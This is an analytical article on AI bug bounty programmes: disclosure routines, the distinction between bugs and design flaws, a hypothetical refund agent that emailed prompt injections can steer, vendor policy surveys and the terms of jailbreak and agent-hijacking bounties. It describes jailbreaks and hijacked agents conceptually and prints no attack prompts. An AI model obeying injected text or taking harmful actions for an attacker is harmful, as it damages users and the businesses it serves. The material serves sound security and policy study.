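# Bug bounties for AI systems: do they find design flaws or only surface bugs?

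## Bug bounties, bugs and design flaws: the basic terms

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a fault, under published or private rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s. AI companies now make them too, for faults ranging from ordinary website errors to ways of getting a model to act against its owner's wishes. Critics think the rules and prices favour small, self-contained mistakes over faults in a system's design or business rules, while defenders think a programme with well-chosen targets finds those too. The dispute depends on a distinction between bugs and design flaws that dates from the early 2000s, and on a reporting routine older than today's AI products.

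### The path of a report

The *VDP Platform Bug Bounty Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a bounty as a financial incentive for outside researchers to find and report vulnerabilities in specific systems. It comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian federal agencies run bounties. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* similarly defines a bounty as a disclosure programme that pays for reports meeting specific criteria. Its publisher, CERT/CC, is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find faults and companies that must fix them. Each programme sets these limits in its scope, the list of products and fault types it covers. A fault outside the scope normally earns nothing, however serious it is.

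CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a report into discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In the discovery phase, a researcher might look up her own order on a shop's website and find that the page also shows another customer's order number. She then writes a report. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), which required federal agencies to publish rules for reporting faults, shows roughly what such a report contains: a description of the fault, its location and potential impact, the technical details needed to reproduce it, and any proof-of-concept code (a small program that demonstrates the fault). She sends the report through a web form, often on a commercial platform such as HackerOne or Intigriti that handles reports for many companies.

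The next step is triage, which sorts incoming reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and out of scope, and gives the valid ones a severity. According to Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, the platform's team first tries to reproduce the fault and checks that it is in scope. HackerOne's *How Triage Works* says an analyst suggests a severity under CVSS and an award from the programme's price table, both of which the company's own staff may change. CVSS is a standard scheme that scores a fault from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. If somebody else reported the same order page last week, our researcher's report closes as a duplicate, usually without payment. Other reports close as "informative" (true, but nothing to fix), not applicable or spam, and a closed report can affect the researcher's reputation on the platform. According to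 HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that has passed triage can, in rare cases, later turn out to be a duplicate.

A company may pay for a bug report before it fixes the fault. *HackerOne Process*, the published internal routine of the software company GitLab, lets staff pay part of an award at triage. After 30 days, they may pay an approved award even if no one has confirmed a fix. A payment is therefore good evidence that a company judged a report valid, but much weaker evidence that the fault is gone. Reports that chain several vulnerabilities together do not fit easily into a routine built around one fault per report, and GitLab has a special procedure for them.

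Public disclosure comes last, or nearly last, since other organisations may still have to install the fix. (For a web page that the shop runs itself, repairing and deploying are the same act.) Programmes differ over who controls disclosure. CISA's 2020 directive bars agencies from restricting what a reporter publishes, apart from asking for a reasonable, time-limited delay. In July 2026, CISA and partner agencies in several countries extended similar advice to software suppliers and online services in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guide recommends against blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements. Because the guide is only advice, a private bounty may still require silence.

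### Who earns money, for what, and with what access

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets rules for reporting faults to a company but, unlike a bug bounty, doesn't promise payment. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform with a commercial interest in the subject, describes such policies in its *Ultimate Guide to Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023) as a complement to bounties and penetration tests that lets anyone on the internet report a fault out of goodwill. When Piao, Li and Woods (2025) sorted AI companies' policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, they counted a document as a bounty if it offered a financial reward. CISA's directive requires federal disclosure policies to be open to the general public, whereas a bounty may admit only selected researchers. CISA also notes that rewards may attract people who would otherwise never have looked for faults, but may also bring in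 more low-quality reports.

The other arrangements start from a contract or an assignment. Usage is loose (some firms sell penetration tests under the name of audits, and AI companies call many kinds of adversarial testing "red teaming"), but the usual differences are these:

| Arrangement | Who earns money | For what | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Nobody | Reports come in unpaid | Whatever the public has |
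| Bug bounty | Usually the first outsider to report a fault | Each valid fault within scope, priced largely by severity | Mostly public access, sometimes test accounts or early releases |
| Penetration test | A hired team | A fixed period of trying to break into an agreed system | Set by contract, from public access up to source code |
| Red-team exercise | A hired or in-house team | Pursuing an adversary's goal, such as stealing data, by whatever route works | Often what the imagined adversary would have |
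| Audit | A commissioned examiner | An examination of an agreed scope and a report on the whole of it | Guaranteed, and as deep as the scope requires |

A bounty hunter who spends a month on a system and finds nothing earns nothing, and the company may never learn that she looked, whereas an auditor who finds nothing must still report what he examined. Testers also differ, separately, in how much access they have. Most bounty work is black-box, meaning that the tester can use only the system's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also see the code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the data or the company's records.

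### Bugs, flaws and business logic

Gary McGraw, a software-security consultant, says he introduced the terms "bug" and "flaw" to the literature in *From the Ground Up* (2003), his write-up of the 2003 DIMACS Workshop on Software Security, which he chaired. He wanted a separate word for design problems because he thought the field paid too little attention to architecture, the way the parts of a system fit together. He uses "bug" for a fairly simple implementation mistake that is easy to find and fix, and "flaw" for a defect in the design. Peterson's mailing-list reply to McGraw in *Bugs and flaws* (2006) distinguishes the two by where the fix belongs. Programmers can and should fix a bug locally, where it occurs, whereas a flaw may need to be fixed at a different level of the system.

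McGraw's best example comes from his column *How Flawed Is Microsoft?* (2006). Microsoft deliberately designed Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s, to let a picture contain code that the computer would run while displaying it. Years later, attackers used this feature to install spyware on what some experts estimated was at least a million machines. The danger was in the specification itself, so a reviewer who checked the program against it line by line could have passed all of it.

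In the column and again in *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, an article for software developers, McGraw said that flaws make up about half of all security defects, citing his own experience and Microsoft's. Neither piece gives a count, and his company sold design reviews, so the figure is best read as a practitioner's estimate. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (2014), by a group of fourteen specialists including McGraw, Arce and Clark-Fisher, keeps the distinction between bugs and flaws and adds that a flaw may show up in the code but originates in a mistake or oversight in the design. The security guide *Insecure Design* explains that even a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because the necessary control was never created.

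An implementation bug is a local mistake in code or configuration that a programmer can correct without changing the design. A design flaw is a fault in how a system is meant to work, and it remains even if every component does what its designers specified. AI researchers often use "flaw" more broadly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed common reporting form for AI systems, applies the word to any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy. A "flaw report" in this sense may concern only a typing error.

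Business logic flaws are the design flaws that matter most for automated services. They are faults in the rules of a process, such as who may do what, how often and in what order, that allow a series of permitted steps to cause harm. *Business logic vulnerability*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives examples such as handing over a product before verifying the transaction, or letting transactions above $2,000 go through without human review. OWASP's rule of thumb is that a fault is probably a business logic flaw if a tester must truly understand the business to understand the fault. *Business Logic Errors*, from the research organisation MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that scanning tools struggle to find these flaws because the operations involved produce no clear error in the code, so telling misuse from legitimate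 use requires knowledge of the business rules.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and reproducibility

AI models introduce two more kinds of fault. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests.

A prompt injection is third-party text, such as an email or web page, that a model treats as instructions. The writer of that text doesn't need an account with the service, and the person using the model may not notice the injection.

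A triage team first tries to reproduce the reported fault, which can be harder with an AI system. HackerOne treats a triaged fault as "live and reproducible". In ordinary software, that is usually easy to judge because the same input mostly leads to the same steps, though timing faults are a familiar exception. Piao and colleagues contrast this with AI systems, which operate on probabilistic rules learned from data. A language model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so two identical emails can get different replies.

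A report that an analyst can't reproduce during triage may still describe a serious fault in the deployed system, because some attacks work only some of the time. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in ten has only a 41% chance of appearing in five tries, and an analyst would need 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Yet someone who sends the same attack a thousand times can expect about a hundred successes.

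The analyst also needs to know exactly what to test, because trying the attack on a newer version of the model is a different experiment. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the location, but most of the reporting systems the study surveyed collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. For AI systems, "reproducible" probably has to mean a success rate over a stated number of tries on a stated version.

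### A refund agent with four faults

Imagine a shop whose AI agent reads customers' emails and may refund up to $200 without human approval. The shop has four faults:

- (a) A page on its website shows another customer's order number. This is an implementation bug: one page lacks a check that the other pages make, and a programmer can add it without touching anything else.
- (b) Text in an email can steer the agent. This is a prompt injection.
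- (c) The $200 limit applies per message, so five messages refund $1,000 on a $250 order. This is a business logic flaw, because the shop's rules permit each of the five refunds.
- (d) Staff review only refunds above $200, so nobody sees any of this. This is a flaw of oversight, a design flaw in the human procedure around the software.

Fault (a) is the one our researcher reported above, and it fits the routine well. Fault (c) makes a customer who honestly asks for the full $250 back wait for a member of staff, but not one who collects $200 five times. Arce and colleagues mention cash machines, where most customers may withdraw only up to a certain amount per day. That limit applies to something the customer cannot multiply, whereas the shop's limit applies to each message, and a customer can send as many messages as he likes. A black-box tester cannot see fault (d) directly, because the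 review rule is in the staff's instructions. Fault (d) also makes the other faults worse, since it removes the people who might have noticed them.

Bugs and flaws overlap. McGraw called them two ends of a spectrum, with some defects hard to place. His later slides, *How to Avoid the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, give forgetting to authenticate the user as the simplest flaw, though many programmers would call it a bug. Fault (a) could also be classed as a flaw. If the page shows whichever order matches a number the visitor supplies, MITRE's catalogue files that weakness under business logic errors. Arce and colleagues list failing to keep data separate from instructions among the classic design flaws. An agent that reads its instructions and its customers' emails as one stream of text has that problem throughout, even though fault (b) sounds local because it arrives as bad input.

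Whether fault (c) is an implementation bug or a design flaw depends on the shop's written policy, which no outsider has seen. If the policy said $200 per order and a programmer counted per message by mistake, the five refunds came from an implementation bug, and moving one counter would fix it. If the policy said $200 per message, the code is correct and the policy has to change. An outsider would see the same refunds in both cases.

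## What AI companies' bounty rules pay for and exclude

Of the refund agent's four faults, only the leaking order page (a) would qualify under almost any software company's rules. Companies differ on whether they pay for the others, and AI companies disagree most about faults that come from the model itself. OpenAI and Google now pay for some prompt injections, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay tens of thousands of dollars for certain universal jailbreaks. But most companies that sell AI products had published nothing about either kind of fault when Piao and colleagues surveyed their rules in 2025.

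### The 2025 survey of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues selected 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market-research firm, maintains. They used nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms. They looked for each company's reporting rules on the bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites list a security contact, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found 168 documents and divided them by heading into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection for researchers.

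Forty-eight of the vendors mentioned AI faults explicitly. The researchers sorted 422 passages from those vendors' policies by theme. As a check, two of them first coded the same 100 passages separately and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also found 205 AI-related changes in archived versions of the policies between 2018 and August 2025, when their data end.

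About 36% of the vendors had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the remaining 8% or so offered only a contact address or form. Only 18% mentioned AI faults in their rules. Among model providers the share was 48%, perhaps because many other vendors build on a model that somebody else controls. These figures describe published rules. A company without a channel may still hire penetration testers, and ten of the bounties were private, so the researchers couldn't see what they covered.

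Among the policies that did mention AI, the researchers counted how often each type of fault was explicitly in or out of scope. These are some of the main types:

| Type of fault | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
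| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, and a few rewritten policies could change any row, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies readily accept faults they can describe by a familiar security result, such as one customer reading another's data, but are less willing to accept faults described by what the model says. Both descriptions can apply to the same event, since the customer may have used a prompt injection to get the data. A company that excludes "prompt injection" by name might therefore still pay for reports of some of its consequences.

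Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for their exclusions, and seven said they expected the behaviour from the model. Five said nobody could reproduce such faults reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, said they had no direct way to fix the problem. Excluding expected behaviour could also exclude many design flaws.

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains more fully why Google excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so its effect on other people is hard to assess. Google also pays whoever reports a fault first, and it found no good rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Two researchers may exploit one weakness with differently worded inputs, or two weaknesses with similar inputs. Any programme that pays per fault faces this difficulty.

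Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive (46 vendors): these had clarified how they handle AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla, actively sought such reports and supplied guidance. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, simply added AI products or fault types to their existing lists. The last eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel.
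- Silent (115 vendors): these had reporting rules or a contact address but had not updated them for AI.
- Restrictive (103 vendors): seven of these refused AI reports outright, and the other 96 had no channel for reports of any kind.

The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, since most of the companies given it had never restricted AI reports in particular. A policy that doesn't mention AI faults is also hard to interpret. The coding assistant Cursor had such a policy, yet Piao and colleagues note that Cursor had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

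The nine active companies also differed in how they judged reports. Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI faults and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mainly to refine its prices and criteria. Meta listed factors that reduce a payout, such as a fault giving only limited internal access, and excluded behaviour that nobody could reproduce consistently. Mozilla, which runs the 0DIN bounty for generative AI, was also one of the nine.

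The survey then compared these rules with about 320 public incidents from 2011 to 2024 in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures from journalists, researchers and users. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content problems. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) accounted for less than 10%, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft covered them at length in their rules. The rules also came late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor clearly said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

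The mismatch is weaker evidence against bounties than it first appears. The database depends heavily on news coverage, which favours visible failures, so it misses data leaks that companies quietly repair. A chatbot can also give a harmful false answer that bounty hunters aren't well placed to find. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such content through separate reporting channels and by monitoring use, but they don't argue that bounties should cover it.

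### The main programmes since the survey

OpenAI's rules have changed the most. A version published on Bugcrowd before March 2025 excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers could report them through a feedback form but were not paid for doing so. The rules made an exception for model output with a directly verifiable security effect on one of OpenAI's services.

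The company began paying for some of these issues through contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications from late August 2025 and offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer biological and chemical safety questions. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety bounty for harmful behaviour that doesn't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 9 July made the biology contest a permanent private programme. The survey's description of OpenAI as sending AI reports to an unpaid channel is therefore out of date.

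Anthropic already paid for universal jailbreaks when Piao and colleagues did their work. Its *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered invited researchers up to $15,000 and early access to unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) makes the programme continuous and concentrates on biology. In July 2026 the company added a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal.

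Google had accepted some AI reports since 2023. In October 2025 it gave them their own programme, with a single reward table for abuse and security faults, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists the programme's rewards, and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists its exclusions. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for safety reports, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* gives OpenAI's latest rewards for security reports.

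| Programme and date of terms | Pays for | Excludes | Who may join | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security (prices November 2026, other terms before March 2025) | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API platform | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other output without a verifiable security effect | The public | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Silence until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days |
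| OpenAI Safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | The public, through Bugcrowd | $7,500 | Same basic rules as the Security bounty |
| OpenAI Bio (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Other faults | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
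| Anthropic Model Safety (March 2026) | Novel universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Ordinary technical vulnerabilities, which have a separate reporting route | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement that also covers repaired jailbreaks |
| Google AI (October 2025) | Harmful actions, data theft, model theft and similar results | Jailbreaks, prompt injections that affect only content, alignment issues | The public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Google's general bounty allows publication after reasonable notice |

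The three public programmes exclude jailbreaks, and the two private ones pay almost exclusively for them. These companies are still unlikely to pay anyone who finds a jailbreak outside biology or hacking, or who doesn't want to sign an agreement.

### The tests for an agent fault

OpenAI's Safety bounty accepts a prompt injection if the attacker's text can hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many tries that rate is based on, which matters a lot for borderline reports.

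Suppose an analyst runs an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. If the tries are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will fail about one time in six, while an attack with a true rate of 40% will pass more than one time in three. With a hundred tries and a pass mark of fifty, each of these mistakes would happen less than 3% of the time. The rule gives triage staff a test they can run, but it excludes attacks that seldom work and are easy to repeat.

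OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm" when a researcher reports a harmful agent action that its list doesn't name, but the announcement sets no minimum loss. If a finding falls outside all the listed categories, the researcher must show a direct path to user harm and provide "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and OpenAI then decides case by case whether to pay. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward goes to consistently reproducible, high-severity issues that also come with clear recommended steps or mitigations.

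According to SecurityWeek, these rules expressly cover "design and implementation issues" that could lead to material harm, so they don't exclude design flaws as such. If the refund agent were an OpenAI product, the five refunds on one order (c) might well qualify. The exploit works every time, it costs the shop $750 more than the customer paid, and counting refunds per order is an obvious discrete remedy. The email that steers the agent (b) would qualify if it worked in at least half the tries, but it is much harder to name a discrete remedy for its cause, the mixing of instructions with customers' emails.

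Google pays for prompt injections that do something to the victim, but not for those that only change the content of a reply. One of its examples, according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*, is third-party text that makes Google Home open a smart lock. Other qualifying results include stealing a model's parameters and manipulating a victim's AI environment in a lasting way.

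Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* come closer to business logic. They define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. The shop's $200 limit per message fits that definition rather well. The rules also describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", the phrase that Piao and colleagues chose for their title. Their survey cites this reasoning as a ground on which vendors exclude content safety. But Google uses it to explain why the company usually adds protections against exploitation at scale instead of removing the feature, and the programme accepts abuse risks in every service that Google's main bounty covers, so the phrase is weak evidence that Google turns such reports away.

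### The tests for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot test a jailbreak on every possible request, so in their private programmes they judge whether it is universal by using a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse to answer.

The April version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt to get answers to all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first entrant to succeed and could give smaller awards for partial success. The earlier GPT-5 contest had ten questions and also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered them all using several different prompts, so the prize for a single prompt that worked on every question was $15,000 higher.

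Requiring a prompt to succeed on more questions can make a contest much harder. A prompt that succeeds on each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on all five questions in about 33% of runs, but on all ten in only about 11%. Real successes are unlikely to be independent, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one question will often defeat them on the next. The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. Even so, failures to win the two contests should not be treated as equivalent.

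Anthropic gives accepted participants its questions on biological threats and free access to a copy of its latest model and the filters around it. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, screen for harmful requests and answers. To earn a reward, a jailbreak must be new and universal and get past the classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It decides at its sole discretion, so researchers can't calculate the award in advance.

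The sliding scale measures how useful a model's answers are, which a simple count of answered questions would miss. A model might answer every question with vague or wrong information, which would break the company's policy without helping anyone build a weapon. However, outsiders cannot check the grading because both the questions and the rubric are confidential.

For hacking, Anthropic uses a published severity framework. According to El lado del mal, its criteria include how widely known a technique is, how easily someone could turn it into an automated tool, and whether it works for one prompt, one type of prompt or everything the user asks afterwards. The framework grades jailbreaks that are less than universal by breadth instead of excluding them. It also partly addresses Google's objection that the impact of a jailbreak is hard to assess.

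### What the prices reward

In the 2025 survey, 33 bounties published their rewards for AI faults. Twenty paid the same as for traditional vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more for AI faults of comparable severity, and four paid less. Piao and colleagues found no AI reward above the maximum for the most severe traditional vulnerability.

That ceiling still holds at OpenAI, though its rewards have risen steeply. The company raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. On 2 November 2026 it raised its lower rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical faults more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security, and a critical fault in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000.

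The figure of $172,000 in the headlines comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a fault in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for researchers in the top loyalty tier. The total of $171,925 implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

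Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that this sum was an illustration, not one OpenAI had paid. It also reports OpenAI's example of a fault that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure, about eight times the old reward, matches the $30,000 base with all three multipliers. A newcomer who reports such a fault in an older feature could expect at most $34,500 with the quality bonus, about five times the old reward.

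Published maximums are also a poor guide to what a particular report earns. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a vulnerability that exposed private chats, when the maximum was already $100,000. OpenAI's new prices also apply to reports still awaiting a reward, and researchers it paid in the 30 days before the announcement receive any difference.

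The November increase applied to OpenAI's Security bounty. If the Safety bounty's $7,500 limit from March still stands, it is a quarter of the base reward for a critical vulnerability in a core product, so a researcher's reward can depend heavily on which programme handles the report. OpenAI sends reports about access beyond a user's permissions to the Security bounty, and its staff may move other reports between the two programmes. A report of a hijacked agent that leaks a customer's data could plausibly belong to either. Google offers up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data through its AI products, twice the $7,500 Safety limit, and $5,000 or less for less serious results such as help with phishing.

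OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, which is more than its base reward for most critical vulnerabilities. This is a big change for a company that once described model safety issues as unsuitable for a bounty, but the higher reward covers only one kind of harm and is open only to researchers OpenAI has accepted.

### Who may report, and what they may publish

Some companies have become more selective since the survey, mainly because AI tools have made reports easy to produce. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. The company temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).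 Piao and colleagues had counted GitHub among the vendors with an unpaid channel for AI issues. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

The platforms have also changed their rules. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's jailbreak bounties, began requiring researchers to verify their identity before submitting reports, according to Ng in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. In October it gave companies more control over how many reports their public programmes receive. Such measures may help good reports get reviewed, but a limit on volume can also turn away a valid report that arrives late.

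Secrecy rules are strictest where companies pay for jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not publish the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic may use and publish the data they submit indefinitely. There are obvious reasons to keep the test questions and any working jailbreak for biological weapons secret. Permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works is harder to justify, and CISA's 2026 guide advises against blanket agreements of this kind.

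Companies publish more about ordinary vulnerabilities. OpenAI lists confirmed ones on a disclosure page under CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, and credits the reporter on request. Under its general bounty, Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the repair and seven since the reward. Researchers may remain anonymous and propose edits. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt.

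Google's announcement doesn't mention its AI programme separately. If the same threshold applies there, a $15,000 report about stolen data would become public, while a $5,000 report about a manipulated model would not.

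## The case that bounties reward narrow bugs

Critics mainly argue that a bounty can accept design flaws and still receive very few reports of them because of how it pays. A company that pays per finding rewards whatever is quickest to find and prove. It usually pays only the first person to report a fault, so a long investigation may earn nothing. It also wants each report to identify a discrete fault and fix, which many design flaws don't have. And outsiders usually can't see the business rules they would need to judge whether a system is working as it should.

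The critics who make parts of this argument want different things. McGraw thinks testing a system from the outside cannot replace analyzing its design, and his research group, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, takes the same view in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), calls for more and broader bounties. Academic researchers have mostly studied bounty hunting as a job, including its pay, competition and disputes, and many want to improve it.

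### What an hour of searching earns

The incentive is easiest to see in numbers, and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a narrow bug, such as the shop's leaking order page (a), takes 8 hours to find and report, with a 0.4 chance of a $600 payment. A design flaw takes 120 hours, with a 0.1 chance of $5,000. A researcher's expected hourly pay is the chance of payment times the reward, divided by the hours:

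- Narrow bug: 0.4 × $600 ÷ 8 = $30 an hour
- Design flaw: 0.1 × $5,000 ÷ 120 ≈ $4 an hour

The reward for the design flaw is more than eight times as large, but she can expect to earn much less per hour looking for it. To match $30 an hour, the company would have to offer $36,000. If the chance of payment rose to 0.4, $9,000 would be enough. The company expects to spend $3,600 on each 120-hour search either way, but it gets four times as many reports at the higher chance. So the rules for accepting reports matter as well as the size of the reward.

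A company controls only part of that chance. The 0.1 might combine a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw, a 0.5 chance of reporting it first and a 0.4 chance that the company accepts it. Accepting every such report would then raise the overall chance only to 0.25, and the matching reward would be $14,400. The company could also reduce the hours needed, for instance by giving researchers test accounts or design documents. With an overall chance of 0.4 and the original $5,000 reward, the design flaw would pay as well per hour as the narrow bug if it took about 67 hours.

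Even with equal expected pay, looking for a design flaw would be much riskier. In 120 hours, the researcher could make 15 separate attempts at narrow bugs, with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of earning nothing (0.6¹⁵, if the attempts are independent). If she spends those hours on one design flaw, she has a 90% chance of earning nothing, even when the reward is $36,000. Someone who lives on bounties would probably want much more than $36,000 to take that risk.

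For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Hunters rated rewards and learning opportunities as the most important benefits. Scope mattered most when they chose between programmes, partly because they used it to estimate how likely they were to find a bug. Reputation was among the least important motives, which weakens the reply that prestige makes deep findings worth the effort.

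Interviewees valued the flexibility of the work but described stress and uncertainty. The hunters' main complaints were about unresponsive staff and disputes over how a company graded a report. A dispute over a report that took 120 hours puts far more work at risk of going unpaid than a dispute over one that took 8. OpenAI reserves the right to change a report's priority and reward at its sole discretion, though it promises to explain any downgrade in detail.

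This evidence fits the critics' argument but doesn't test it. Akgul and colleagues began collecting answers in 2019, before the current AI bounties existed. They recruited many respondents from people with a recent public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, so the survey probably missed hunters who had given up after a long unpaid search. The survey also supports a reply to the critics, since a researcher who cares about learning may choose the $4-an-hour problem anyway. A university or security company may pay her salary. OpenAI's older rules also allowed rewards for academic research on model safety, in "very limited cases".

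The evidence on how strongly money influences bounty hunters is mixed. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an estimate by Sridhar and Ng, based on more than 3,800 programme-months of HackerOne data, that researchers respond only weakly to bounty size. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it raised its rewards in July 2024. If hunters respond weakly to money, the hourly figures are a poor guide to what they look for, and larger bounties for design flaws won't help much. The critics are right about the incentive if hunters respond strongly, in which case companies could change it by paying more for design flaws.

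### The race to report first

Oyama and colleagues build on an economic model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. The company pays only for the first valid report, and pays nothing if an attacker exploits the bug first. If everyone searches equally hard, each of *s* searchers has a 1/*s* chance of being first. The model assumes that non-experts look only for less severe bugs, because severe ones take them too much effort to find.

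This supports the idea that searches that take more effort attract fewer people, but it is only indirect evidence about design flaws. In the model, "severe" means a High or Critical CVSS rating. A one-line coding mistake can get such a rating, while a serious design flaw may be hard to score at all.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models difficulty more directly. Anyone who searches has a probability *q* of finding a given bug, with a lower *q* for a more complex bug, and one randomly chosen finder gets the prize. If *n* people search, each person's chance of the prize works out as (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) ÷ *n*. The values of *q* below are invented:

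| Bug | Chance of the prize when searching alone | Chance with nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (*q* = 0.9) | 90% | 10% |
| Hard (*q* = 0.05) | 5% | 4% |

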